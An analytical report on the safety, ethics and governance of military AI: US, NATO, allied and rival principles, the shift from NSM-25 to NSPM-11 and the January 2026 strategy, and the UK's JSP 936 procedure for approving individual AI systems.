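# Safety, ethics and governance of military AI: what armed forces have adopted, and whether it supports trust and arms control

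## Military AI and the claim that safety builds trust

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that once needed human perception or judgment, such as reading surveillance images, ranking possible targets or steering a drone that has lost its radio link. Much of it is not used to fire weapons. In 2012 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the current administration calls the Department of War) issued a policy on autonomy in weapons. Since then defence ministries, alliances and groups of states have added declared principles, approval procedures, tests and international pledges. The people who write these rules want them to prevent accidents. Many also say the rules will build trust, so that commanders can rely on their machines, allies can operate together, and rivals can avoid a war that neither side wants. How much trust the rules can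 build depends on how easily a government can undo them and on whose trust they are meant to earn.

### What armed forces use AI for

The Maven Smart System, an American platform made by Palantir, covers many military uses of AI. In intelligence analysis, AI tools search sensor feeds, satellite images and communications traffic for patterns that human analysts might miss. Maven combines these sources. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems.

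The same platform, Maven, is also a decision-support system, meaning software that gathers, ranks or recommends things such as possible targets while a person formally decides. Officials quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) said it helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. Its users rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 by September. These figures measure the pace of the strikes and the spread of the software, but they don't show how many strikes hit the right target.

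In logistics, armed forces use AI to predict when equipment will fail, route supply convoys and allocate spare parts. Edwards (2026) reported in *Cameron Stanley* that Maven now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting. Stanley, the AI chief, conceded later that month that the department was still poor at connecting its supply-chain data. In cyber operations, a typical task is to find a previously unknown software flaw and write code to exploit it. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) noted in a brief on a June 2026 executive order that advanced models can do both with little human input. Armed forces seldom disclose when they have used such a model.

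Autonomous weapon systems are the most disputed military use of AI. Under the US definition, such a weapon can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on, with no more input from an operator; other states define them differently. The idea predates the current wave of AI. Israel's Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radar emitters in the early 1990s, and arguably met the US definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). The V2U, a more recent Russian munition, waits in the air for a target and can reportedly find, choose and attack one with no radio link to an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system, by contrast, engages only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, operators chose the final target groups at Russian airfields,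 and software on each drone could complete the attack after the signal dropped.

A weapon's category depends on how it is operated as well as how it is built. Anduril's Altius drones could plausibly run a whole mission by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decides whether to attack. That restraint is part of the operating procedure, so an outsider cannot see it by looking at the drone.

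### The law that already applies

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, has no rules specific to AI. It applies to the people who plan, order and carry out attacks, whatever tools they use. *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law* (Liivoja, 2025) sets out the main rules. Distinction requires forces to direct attacks only against lawful military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. A lawful attack may therefore kill civilians, and a tool that helps estimate the blast radius or the number of people nearby directly informs the proportionality judgment. The rule on precautions in attack, in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the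 Geneva Conventions, requires constant care to spare civilians. Planners must also choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise incidental harm, as far as is feasible.

No express rule requires a weapon to be reliable, or its user to understand how it works. Liivoja argues that both requirements follow indirectly, because a commander who cannot anticipate what a weapon will do cannot take precautions with it. But the law of war does not protect soldiers from their own side's fire, so a system prone to friendly fire could be lawful and still unsafe. The law also does not specify how far a human must intervene in a weapon's operation.

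Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior answers for the war crimes of subordinates under his or her effective control if the superior knew, or had reason to know, of the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime, and a drone cannot commit one. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation seen twenty minutes earlier. The tanks scatter, and the swarm hunts them one by one and attacks in a way that breaks the law. It is unsettled whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible for this. The state's responsibility is clearer. It is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches an international obligation, even if no individual has been found guilty.

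Those rules govern attacks. A weapons review is a legal check, done before a force fields a weapon, that the force can use it in accordance with international law. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a review from every state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The United States never ratified the protocol and reviews its weapons under its own policy. With AI, lawyers must examine algorithms and data as well as hardware, and must repeat the review if the system keeps learning. There are few precedents for this, according to *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research.

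Two features of the Article 36 review limit how much it can build trust. The duty to review covers weapons, means and methods of warfare, so a state may conclude that software which only recommends targets falls outside it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for closing that gap by treating the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Article 36 also does not oblige a state to publish its findings, so a thorough review may reassure the state's own commanders while a rival learns nothing from it.

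### Who can change the rules

Governments have put their commitments on military AI into instruments of very unequal strength. The table ranks them by legal force, weakest first.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who can change or waive it |
|---|---|---|
| Declared principle | Nobody in law | The ministry or alliance that declared it |
| Political declaration | Nobody in law | Each endorsing state, for itself |
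| Internal directive | The department's own personnel | The department's leaders, or the head of government by order |
| Statute | The government as a whole | The legislature; officials may waive only what the statute lets them |
| Treaty | The states that have joined, towards one another | The parties together; one state can only leave on the treaty's terms |

A political declaration is a slightly stronger commitment than a principle, because a government makes it to other governments and may face diplomatic consequences for abandoning it. The US-sponsored Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy places no legal duty on the states that endorse it. By November 2024, 58 states had done so, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

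A directive has more force domestically because personnel must obey it, but the officials it restrains can waive or change it. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, requires senior officials to review certain weapons, but the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive that review for "urgent military need". The official in charge of the policy when it was reissued in 2023 told reporters that it doesn't prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The same document rescinded the previous administration's memorandum on AI in national security.

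Congress has so far legislated mainly to keep itself informed. The Pentagon must notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, and a later statute requires notice of waivers. Neither provision gives Congress a veto. A draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 would write the directive's review process into law, but *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) described its passage through the full Congress as uncertain.

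Treaties are the hardest commitments to leave. A state that wants to leave Additional Protocol I must give a year's notice, and if it is at war when the year runs out, it stays bound until the conflict ends. But treaties bind only the states that join them, and by mid-2026 more than a decade of talks had produced no treaty on autonomous weapons.

The ranking looks somewhat different to a foreign government, which can enforce neither another country's statutes nor its directives. A statute still gives it some warning of a change, because the text is public and repealing it takes a legislature. A directive that one official can waive in an emergency offers the least assurance in a crisis, when a rival would most want to rely on it.

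### Whose trust, and in what

The meaning of "trust" often shifts in this debate. An operator's trust is reliance on a system. It is calibrated when it matches the system's reliability in the conditions at hand, and it can be too high or too low. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have led a person to reject it. Persi Paoli and colleagues pair it with the opposite failing, algorithm aversion, in which people ignore the machine altogether. Operators are at least well placed to learn how far to rely on a system, because they can train with it and watch it fail.

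Allies and the public have to trust a force, usually without seeing its software. In NSPM-11, the White House based this trust on "an unbroken chain of command and accountability", and CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the memorandum places accountability in that chain rather than with external regulators. A chain of command can establish who answers for a failure, but it is not evidence that the software works. In a letter on the rewriting of Directive 3000.09, Senator Gallego (2026) warned that an incident could lead allies to deny the United States access, basing or overflight rights, and that an adversary might therefore manipulate a hastily fielded system to cause one.

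*Trust by Design* (Marijan, 2025) defines trust between states as the expectation that others will use AI responsibly and predictably and will uphold their commitments. A rival therefore has to expect restraint, and good engineering does not create that expectation by itself. A missile that hits its targets reliably is more dangerous to the country it is aimed at. Governments seem to know this when they judge each other. In NSPM-11, the White House accused America's competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", which gives their domestic safeguards no credit. There is little reason to expect those competitors to give American safeguards more credit.

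### From safe systems to agreements that hold

The claim that safety supports arms control combines all of these. The argument is that safe systems allow people to trust them to the right degree, which leads to fewer accidents and misreadings. States that suffer fewer of those can then make agreements that hold. In Marijan's more developed version, "trust by design" covers the machine, the organisation that uses it and relations between states. The argument is reasonable, but each step requires something that the previous step does not provide.

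To call a system safe, someone needs evidence and argument that it will behave acceptably in a stated use, which is called assurance. Persi Paoli and colleagues point out that a system that passes its tests in the desert may not perform as well in snow, and that enemies will try to corrupt its training data or deceive its sensors. Tests must therefore resemble wartime conditions, including enemy interference, and testers must repeat them as the system changes.

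Operators can calibrate their trust in a system only if its test results reach them in a form they can act on. They need to know where the system tends to fail and have the time and authority to overrule it.

A lower error rate does not necessarily mean fewer accidents, because the number of mistaken strikes also depends on how many strikes a force carries out. If a force halves its error rate but doubles its strikes, the number of mistaken strikes stays the same. At 13,000 targets, an illustrative error rate of one per cent would mean 130 mistakes. Two systems that each passed their tests could also escalate a crisis by reacting to each other faster than commanders can intervene.

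Misreadings are harder to prevent through engineering. In Marijan's example, a classification error causes a drone to stray across a boundary, and an adversary mistakes it for the start of an attack. This kind of escalation is accidental because it starts with an act that no responsible commander intended, and safer systems should make it rarer. They may also make the remaining cases harder to explain, because a force known for reliable drones will struggle to persuade others that one strayed by mistake. Inadvertent escalation, in which a deliberate act crosses a line that the other side had not made known, can happen even when every machine works perfectly.

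The last and weakest step in the argument is from trust to arms control agreements. Arms control means agreed limits on the development, possession, deployment or use of weapons, and a limit lasts only while each party thinks it worth keeping and can find out whether the other is cheating. Marijan suggests that confidence-building measures, such as notifications and data exchanges, might over time make states willing to accept formal limits. She also recognises that this is circular, because states need trust to agree on rules but build it by keeping them. A rival's willingness may also depend on matters unrelated to the safety of military AI. At a UN conference in March 2025, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, called for trust-building on AI while complaining about American pressure on allies not to sell China advanced semiconductors, a complaint that better testing of American drones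 would not have addressed.

Arms control may also be possible without much trust. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles while trusting each other very little, in part because each could count the other's silos by satellite. If agreements on military AI can also rest on shared interest and verification, meaning ways to check that the other party is complying, then a country's safety practices matter to a rival only to the extent that they produce something the rival can inspect.

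## Principles that defence ministries have declared

A declared principle is the weakest commitment a government can make about military AI, and often the first. Most of the published lists of principles date from 2019 to 2025, and several resemble the American one. In 2026 the US government kept its list but changed much of the surrounding policy, so the American case is a good test of how much an ally or a rival can infer from such a list.

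### The American list and its successors

The Pentagon adopted five principles in February 2020, after 15 months of work by an independent advisory committee, the Defense Innovation Board. *Responsible and Ethical Military AI* (Stanley-Lockman, 2021) describes the board's public consultations, expert roundtables, classified "red team" session and tabletop exercise, and notes that officials from close partner nations took part.

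The principles commit the department to AI that is responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Responsible" means that personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care and remain answerable for how they develop, deploy and use AI. "Equitable" means that the department takes deliberate steps against unintended bias. A system is traceable if the relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its methods, data sources and documentation. It is reliable if it has explicit, well-defined uses and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness for those uses. It is governable if people can detect unintended behaviour and disengage or deactivate the system when such behaviour occurs.

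The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) says on its *Responsible AI* web page that this made the US military the first in the world to adopt ethical principles for AI in its operations. Eighteen months later, Stanley-Lockman found no other country that had adopted such principles for defence. France and Australia had published the most detailed views, though not necessarily as official policy. In 2019 the French armed forces minister had named three principles: respect for international law, sufficient human control and the permanent responsibility of command. In 2021 Australian defence scientists published a method organised around responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability.

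Stanley-Lockman was interested in these differences because of their practical effects on alliances. Allies with different ethical rules may field their systems under different legal authorisations and rules of engagement, which could prevent their forces from working together. A country with a higher threshold for what it will contribute to a coalition may also seem to its partners to be letting others take the risks.

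NATO adopted six principles in October 2021 and kept them when it revised its AI strategy in July 2024, partly because of generative AI. Singapore's defence minister announced four "preliminary" principles, also in October 2021. Britain followed with five in June 2022. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) assesses the ministry's progress in putting responsible AI into practice.

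Outside that group, the documents vary more in type. India's October 2024 framework is a guide to evaluating whether an AI system is trustworthy. Japan's defence ministry issued guidelines in June 2025 for research and development of equipment that uses AI. China has set out its views in a December 2021 position paper on military AI, papers for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, and a November 2025 white paper on arms control. Russia's defence ministry approved a concept in 2022 for developing and using weapons with AI, and has described it to other governments at the UN talks. Israel, which has used AI widely in war, has published no comparable list, but its military has issued statements about particular systems. In a 2024 statement, the military said they were tools for analysts, who must check each target independently.

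| Issuer | Date | Main content | Legal force | Covers weapons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 2019 | International law, sufficient human control, command responsibility | None; ministerial statement | Yes |
| United States | 2020 | Responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable, governable | None in law; internal policy memorandum | Yes, with all other military AI |
| Australia | 2021 | Responsibility, governance, trust, law, traceability | None; technical report | Yes |
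| Singapore | 2021 | Responsible, safe, reliable, robust | None; ministerial statement | Yes, as part of military AI |
| NATO | 2021, kept in 2024 | Lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, bias mitigation | None in law; political commitment by allies | Yes, as part of defence AI |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | Human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, reliability | None in law; ministry policy | Yes |
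| Russia | 2022 | Human control and responsibility, compliance with international law | None internationally; internal concept | Yes, its main subject |
| India | 2024 | Reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, privacy | None in law; guidelines for the armed forces | Yes, as part of military AI |
| Japan | 2025 | Sorting of projects by risk, then legal and technical review | None in law; ministry guidelines | Yes; rules out developing fully autonomous lethal weapons |
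| China | 2021 and 2025 | Human control, prudence, no pursuit of absolute military advantage | None; diplomatic papers | Yes |
| Israel | – | No published list | – | – |

The legal column is nearly uniform, but the documents have different audiences. The American, British, Indian and Japanese texts are instructions for each ministry's own people, so a foreign government can at least ask whether they are being followed. China's papers are addressed to other governments and describe how states, especially the major powers, ought to behave. They set no rules for the People's Liberation Army, so they give outsiders almost nothing to check Chinese conduct against.

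### Where the lists agree

Every government that has published principles accepts that existing international law applies to military AI. Liivoja compared the American, British, NATO and Singaporean principles with three multinational texts and found that NATO and the multinational texts state lawfulness explicitly. NATO names both humanitarian law and human rights law, adding "as applicable" to the latter. The American, British and Singaporean lists have no separate principle of lawfulness, but their governments accept the obligation elsewhere. In Liivoja's view, listing lawfulness beside other principles shows that obeying the law is necessary but not sufficient for responsible use.

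Human responsibility is almost as common. In most of the lists, a person, usually a commander, remains answerable for what a system does. India's framework differs in form, since its five headings describe properties of a system rather than duties of people.

Reliability, or something close to it, appears in the American, British, NATO, Singaporean and Indian lists. This agreement is the least surprising, because no army wants a weapon that fails. Liivoja observes that the word "ethical" in these documents does not refer to a coherent ethical theory, and that some of the principles are prudential. Governments have agreed most easily on what they would have wanted anyway, which makes the agreement durable but means that a rival can infer little about restraint from a promise of reliability.

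### Where they part

The American, British and NATO lists each include a principle on bias, and India's includes fairness, but Singapore's four principles do not mention bias. A targeting system can be biased without anyone being prejudiced. A model trained mostly on images from one region may mistake civilian vehicles for military ones in another, putting people there at risk.

The lists also cover different kinds of understanding. NATO's principles include both explainability and traceability, the United States' include traceability but not explainability, and Britain's use the word "understanding". Traceability concerns how people built and tested a system, while explainability, in its usual technical sense, concerns why the system produced a particular output. The choice of word matters in practice because an officer can have complete records of a large neural network's training data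 and tests and still have no usable explanation of why it marked one building as a target.

The American and NATO lists include governability, which in the American version covers the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Britain and Singapore have no separate principle for this. Of the four, only Britain lists human-centricity as a separate principle, and Liivoja finds that this principle extends well beyond existing law. In its detailed procedures, the British ministry interprets the principle as requiring an assessment of the consequences of AI for everyone it affects, including the targets of military action.

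The widest differences concern human control. The US standard for weapons is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that a person must assess the operational environment and decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but need not control it manually. The weapon may then operate autonomously. US policy therefore permits a weapon that selects its own targets, as long as a person made a sound decision to launch it.

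Governments that promise human control can mean quite different things by it. France speaks of "sufficient" human control. China also uses the language of human control, but in a 2022 paper for the UN talks it described unacceptable autonomous weapons very narrowly, as weapons that are lethal, free of human intervention throughout their operation, impossible to stop once activated, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond what their makers expected. Few militaries would want a weapon with all five features. Russia accepts the need for human control but holds that each state should choose what form that control takes.

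### The Biden memorandum

In October 2024 the US government tried to turn general principles into duties for every national security agency. The objectives of NSM-25, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), were to lead in developing safe AI, to use powerful AI for national security with appropriate safeguards, and to build an international framework for governing AI.

The memorandum required the heads of agencies to monitor, assess and mitigate nine kinds of risk. Several concerned ordinary failures in military use. Operators might rely on a system too much, or might not understand its limits, which could weaken their ability to exercise appropriate judgment. A system might perform badly outside the conditions it was trained for, or a foreign state might deliberately degrade its accuracy.

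A companion framework was to prohibit AI activities that posed unacceptable risks and identify "high-impact" ones that needed minimum safeguards. AI counted as high-impact if its output served as a principal basis for a decision that could create or worsen significant risks, including risks to safety or human rights. Agencies using such AI had to weigh its benefits against its risks, check the quality of its data, test it, reduce harmful bias, train and oversee its users, and monitor it after deployment. They also had to keep an annual inventory of high-impact uses.

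This approach could cover software that only recommends targets, which a state may exempt from weapons review. Under NSM-25, whether a program counted as high-impact depended on how much the decision relied on its output, so a targeting tool that commanders relied on heavily would plausibly have qualified.

Agencies were to create processes for waiving the safeguards on high-impact uses, so that the rules did not block critical missions. The whole structure also depended on a presidential memorandum, which lasted 19 months before the next president replaced it.

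### The January 2026 strategy

By then the Department of War (2026) had changed direction, in an AI strategy that Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January. The strategy directs the military to become an "AI-first" force through seven fast-moving projects, including drone swarms and AI agents for battle management. The department's AI office must get the newest commercial models to users within 30 days of public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth reasoned that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

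The strategy lists test and evaluation among the possible "blockers", alongside contracting, hiring and data sharing. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said the department would now treat such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences." Slow testing can lead to deaths if soldiers go without a tool they need. But the strategy requires the AI office to measure deployment speed, usage and effect on the mission, and sets no matching measure for errors or civilian harm.

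Only one passage deals with "Responsible AI", and it redefines the term. The department must avoid models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and use models free of company usage policies that may limit lawful military uses. Hegseth ordered benchmarks for model "objectivity" within 90 days and "any lawful use" language in contracts for AI services within 180 days.

Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) interprets the contract language to mean that AI need only meet the ordinary legal standard for force, rather than a higher one requiring "meaningful human control". This overstates the change, because meaningful human control was never the American standard, and the clause restricts what a supplier may forbid, so the department can still impose stricter rules on itself. The article is right that the strategy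 omits the ethical principles and that commanders could have to reconcile old guidance with new priorities on their own.

The meaning of "bias" has shifted most clearly. In 2020 it meant unintended bias in a military capability, but in 2026 official documents mostly use it for political slant in a model's answers. In October, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reported that the Pentagon's head of contracting policy had sent acquisition leaders guidance to support President Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". A government can reasonably care about a chatbot's political slant, but an image classifier has none, so it could pass every test of ideological neutrality while confusing ambulances with troop carriers.

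In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, reported early results to a House subcommittee in May. He said that GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial models, had 1.2 million users and more than 60,000 AI agents. Its training had reached just over 30,000 people, or about one user in forty. He called the agents "responsible tools" and did not mention the 2020 principles.

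### NSPM-11 and its four pillars

President Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026, replacing NSM-25 and its associated guidance. The White House organised the policy around four pillars, including adoption and adaptation. Adoption means removing unnecessary barriers and giving national security staff the most advanced models without delay. Adaptation means fitting commercial or open-source AI to military needs, using many suppliers, and building systems in-house where commercial products are inadequate.

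Under the assurance pillar, agencies must test AI and ensure that it is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. A separate order requires the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to standardise test methods. Agencies must also ensure that no company or adversary can disable or change a system without the government's approval, and firms that repeatedly act against the policy can lose their contracts. These two aims are different, because a guarantee that software will remain available is useful to a commander but is not evidence that the software performs well.

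Under the accountability pillar, agencies may not develop or use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance. Commanders and agency heads remain responsible for compliance. These protections concern Americans' rights. Harm to foreign civilians appears only in the introduction, as something that precise AI-enabled operations can minimise.

NSPM-11 defines the four technical terms of the assurance pillar:

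- Reliability is the ability to "perform as required, without failure, under given conditions".
- Robustness is the ability to keep up a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions.
- Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives.
- Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to correct it as needed.

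A drone's target-recognition software illustrates how these properties differ. If it identifies tanks correctly in the desert its makers designed it for, it is reliable there. If it still performs acceptably in snow, it is also robust. Steerability would let its operators set which kinds of target it looks for, and controllability would let them notice and intervene if it began to flag tractors. A system can be highly steerable and still unreliable, because it may perform badly at the task its operators set.

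Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, called this standard "precise" in an analysis for CFR. The definitions separate four properties that people often confuse, but they contain no thresholds, so they are not precise enough to determine whether a system fails. "A level of performance" could mean 60 or 99 per cent, and each agency must still decide what counts as performing "as required".

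Robustness outside intended conditions is more demanding than the 2020 principle of reliability within defined uses, and it suits war better. Steerability addresses general-purpose models, which armed forces did not yet use widely in 2020. But "corrective action" is vaguer than the 2020 requirement that people be able to deactivate a misbehaving system, and none of the four new terms requires anyone to understand how a system works or to keep records that an auditor could follow.

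### Whether the 2020 principles still apply

The 2020 principles appear to remain in force as Pentagon policy, although the January strategy does not name them. NSPM-11 revokes NSM-25 and its associated guidance, but the Secretary of Defense issued the principles more than four years before NSM-25. The best evidence that they remain in force is *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The report describes Responsible AI, in the present tense, as the department's approach to implementing the ethical principles, and treats the January strategy as a clarification of that approach.

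Either of two orders could still lead to a revision of these principles. Hegseth ordered the AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his strategy, and NSPM-11 requires national security agencies to update their policies to match it. Because the principles come from a secretary's memorandum, the Barrier Removal Board could presumably also waive a requirement based only on them.

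Staff can fall short of principles that remain in force. In 2021 the Pentagon issued six further tenets for implementing its principles. When GAO surveyed officials on ten AI projects, four said their project's requirements were not aligned with those tenets, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some projects were at an early stage, and most had taken at least first steps. Ten is also a small sample of the hundreds of projects under way. But Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets are in a memo, not a department instruction. The office that teaches the tenets had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February.

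GAO also records that Responsible AI was originally meant to speed up adoption by overcoming people's uncertainty and hesitancy. Supporters of the principles therefore shared the January strategy's goal of faster adoption. The two differ on whether to treat users' doubts as a reason to produce better evidence or as an obstacle to remove.

### Safeguards and the chain of command

*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, argues that NSPM-11 removed real protections. EPIC points out that the framework under NSM-25 prohibited some uses, identified others for extra scrutiny and set minimum practices, and that NSPM-11 contains nothing equivalent. It also objects that the new text refers to the rights of "American citizens", although constitutional protections also cover many non-citizens.

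NSPM-11 also replaces NSM-25's express requirement that agencies follow international humanitarian and human rights law with a reference to "applicable laws". The United States has the same legal obligations as before, but officials applying the memorandum get less direction about which laws matter in war. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) finds the memorandum's accountability language strong but its enforcement weak, because there is no dedicated oversight body or reporting duty to enforce the bans on censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance.

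The White House's *Fact Sheet* describes NSM-25 as an outdated document that burdened adoption with "ideological mandates" and left the armed forces dependent on single suppliers. The administration relies instead on the chain of command: voters choose the president, the president directs the armed forces, and commanders and agency heads answer for meeting the new memorandum's obligations. A serious argument for this approach is that a committee that approves a system is seldom present when someone uses it, while a commander who will answer for the result has good reason to ask hard questions beforehand.

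Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official responsible for emerging capabilities, sees more continuity than change. He notes in his analysis for CFR that experts from both parties have long wanted humans to remain accountable for military AI. He has doubts about the people who will apply the policy, because accountability works only if they respect checks on their own power.

Horowitz is right about the continuity, but it weakens the administration's case. NSM-25 already required a responsible human chain of command, so this requirement was not new in NSPM-11. NSPM-11 kept it but revoked the inventories, data checks and minimum practices that would have informed commanders' decisions. Commanders can fairly be held responsible for using a tool only if someone has found out how often it is wrong.

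Some of those practices may return, because NSPM-11 orders a new governance policy for AI in national security systems within 90 days. The policy must be as consistent as appropriate with the rules for civilian agencies. EPIC criticised the memorandum four days after it was signed, before the policy was due, so its criticism may not apply to everything issued under the memorandum.

The loss to foreign governments is easier to identify. NSM-25 called for the risk framework to be public as far as feasible, and for agencies' own guidance to be unclassified where possible. NSPM-11 places no such condition on the governance policy it orders. NSM-25 also told the State Department to prepare a strategy for promoting shared norms, including guidance on engaging competitors. NSPM-11 instead requests a diplomatic strategy for working with allies and partners against threats from foreign AI.

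## Procedures for applying the principles to individual systems

A project team cannot work out from a principle such as "reliable" alone whether it may put a particular model into service. Someone must decide how reliable the model has to be, who may accept the remaining risk and what happens when the software changes. Britain, the United States and Japan have written procedures for these decisions, and NATO has been working on one. Britain's procedure is the easiest to examine because the defence ministry has published the main text, much of which is compulsory for its own staff.

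### The British directive

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as Joint Service Publication 936 or JSP 936, applies the ministry's principles to its AI projects. It uses "must" for compulsory actions and "should" for recommended ones. Some safeguards that an outsider might expect to be compulsory are only recommended, such as an independent ethics check for large or ethically risky projects.

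JSP 936 covers software that recognises objects in surveillance images, tools that suggest courses of action to a commander, and language models for personnel work. It leaves out search engines, predictive text on phones, and office tools whose output carries little risk. Decision-support systems must therefore go through the procedure even if the ministry's lawyers conclude that they are not weapons and need no weapons review.

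Each of the UK Ministry of Defence's main organisations must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and every AI project must identify its organisation's officer. By October 2025, 17 bodies had one, including the Army and the UK Hydrographic Office. According to the ministry, the officers make sure that their organisation has people and processes to develop, test and certify systems, but do not do this work themselves. Each organisation's board must also send an annual statement of ethical assurance, with evidence that an auditor could check, to the Second Permanent Under-Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants.

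A project must begin with legal advice and an ethical risk assessment. The team rates the risk by the severity and likelihood of possible harm, and the rating determines who has to approve the project. Projects with minor or moderate risks are approved within the organisation. Those with major risks go to ministry-wide oversight, such as the committee that approves investments. Those with severe or critical risks go to the Second Permanent Under-Secretary or, exceptionally, to ministers, even if the project is low-cost. Ministry policy also calls for special attention to AI that contributes to the use of force or is novel or contentious.

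This system's weakness is that it rates residual risk, the risk that remains if the project's safeguards are in place and work as intended. A team that expects operators to catch the model's mistakes can give its project a lower rating, and so avoid review by senior people who might question that expectation. Operators may miss those mistakes because people tend to trust automated outputs too much (automation bias).

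Before a system enters service, JSP 936 requires its team to define the "operational design domain", the conditions in which the system has to work. The team must show that the system performs acceptably across those conditions, including at their edges, and behaves safely outside them. If the evidence leaves too much uncertainty, the ministry must not adopt the AI. Work on the system or use of it must stop safely when severe harm is occurring, significant harm is imminent or a catastrophic risk is present. If a system in service behaves outside acceptable bounds, its users must withdraw it until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it.

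The ministry softened these requirements in a cover note, which describes the text as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many supporting tools were unfinished. Teams that cannot meet a requirement may "tailor" it, provided they assess and manage the added risk. This is realistic in a new field, but it means that a system can go into service without meeting every compulsory requirement.

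The detailed framework for rating ethical risk is in a second part of JSP 936. *Supporting Resources*, a web page for a set of AI ethics cards made with the ministry's science laboratory, lists that part as unavailable to the public. Outsiders can therefore find out who approves a severe risk but not what makes a risk severe. Suppliers have slightly more guidance, because the ministry's Defence AI Centre has published a handbook for practitioners. The law firm Burges Salmon calls the handbook an important indication of how the ministry expects suppliers to design AI and provide evidence for it.

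### A drone detector under the British rules

As a hypothetical example of how the procedures work together, suppose the Royal Air Force (RAF) wants to protect an airfield with a model that a company already sells to civilian airports. The model searches camera and radar data for small drones and alerts an operator, who decides whether to jam them. Defence Equipment and Support, the Ministry of Defence's procurement body, buys the model and passes it to the RAF.

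| Stage | Main documents | Who decides | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Legal advice, ethical risk assessment | The level of approval that the risk rating requires | The approver refuses |
| Contract | Supplier's proof of competence, record of where the data came from | Procurement team | The supplier cannot provide the evidence |
| Testing | Hazard analysis, performance targets, test results | The owner of the risk | The model misses its targets or fails unsafely |
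| Handover | Approved operating conditions, known errors and weaknesses | RAF's responsible AI officer | The officer does not accept the risk |
| Use | Monitoring records, yearly assurance statement | Operating unit; RAF board for the statement | The model behaves outside acceptable bounds |
| Update | Tests of old and new behaviour, revised risk assessment if needed | Risk owner, or a higher level if the rating rises | The new version is worse or riskier |

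At the proposal stage, the team has to identify everyone the model could affect. If the model misses an armed drone, people on the base may die. If it raises a false alarm, an operator might jam a police drone or disrupt the navigation of a passing air ambulance. The team might still rate the residual risk as moderate, because a person checks each alert and the base keeps its existing radar. The organisation can then approve the project itself. If the model controlled a gun that fired without waiting for the operator, the project would need special attention and probably a much higher level of approval.

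The company's record at airports would be useful evidence, but not enough. Most drones near an airport belong to careless hobbyists, whereas an attacker might fly low at night, send several drones at once or disguise them. For autonomous systems bought from the civilian market, JSP 936 requires teams to identify such differences and test the AI against them. A sensible RAF team would do the same for a detector. It would also want to run the final tests on data the company had not used in training, since a model that does well on familiar examples can do badly on new ones.

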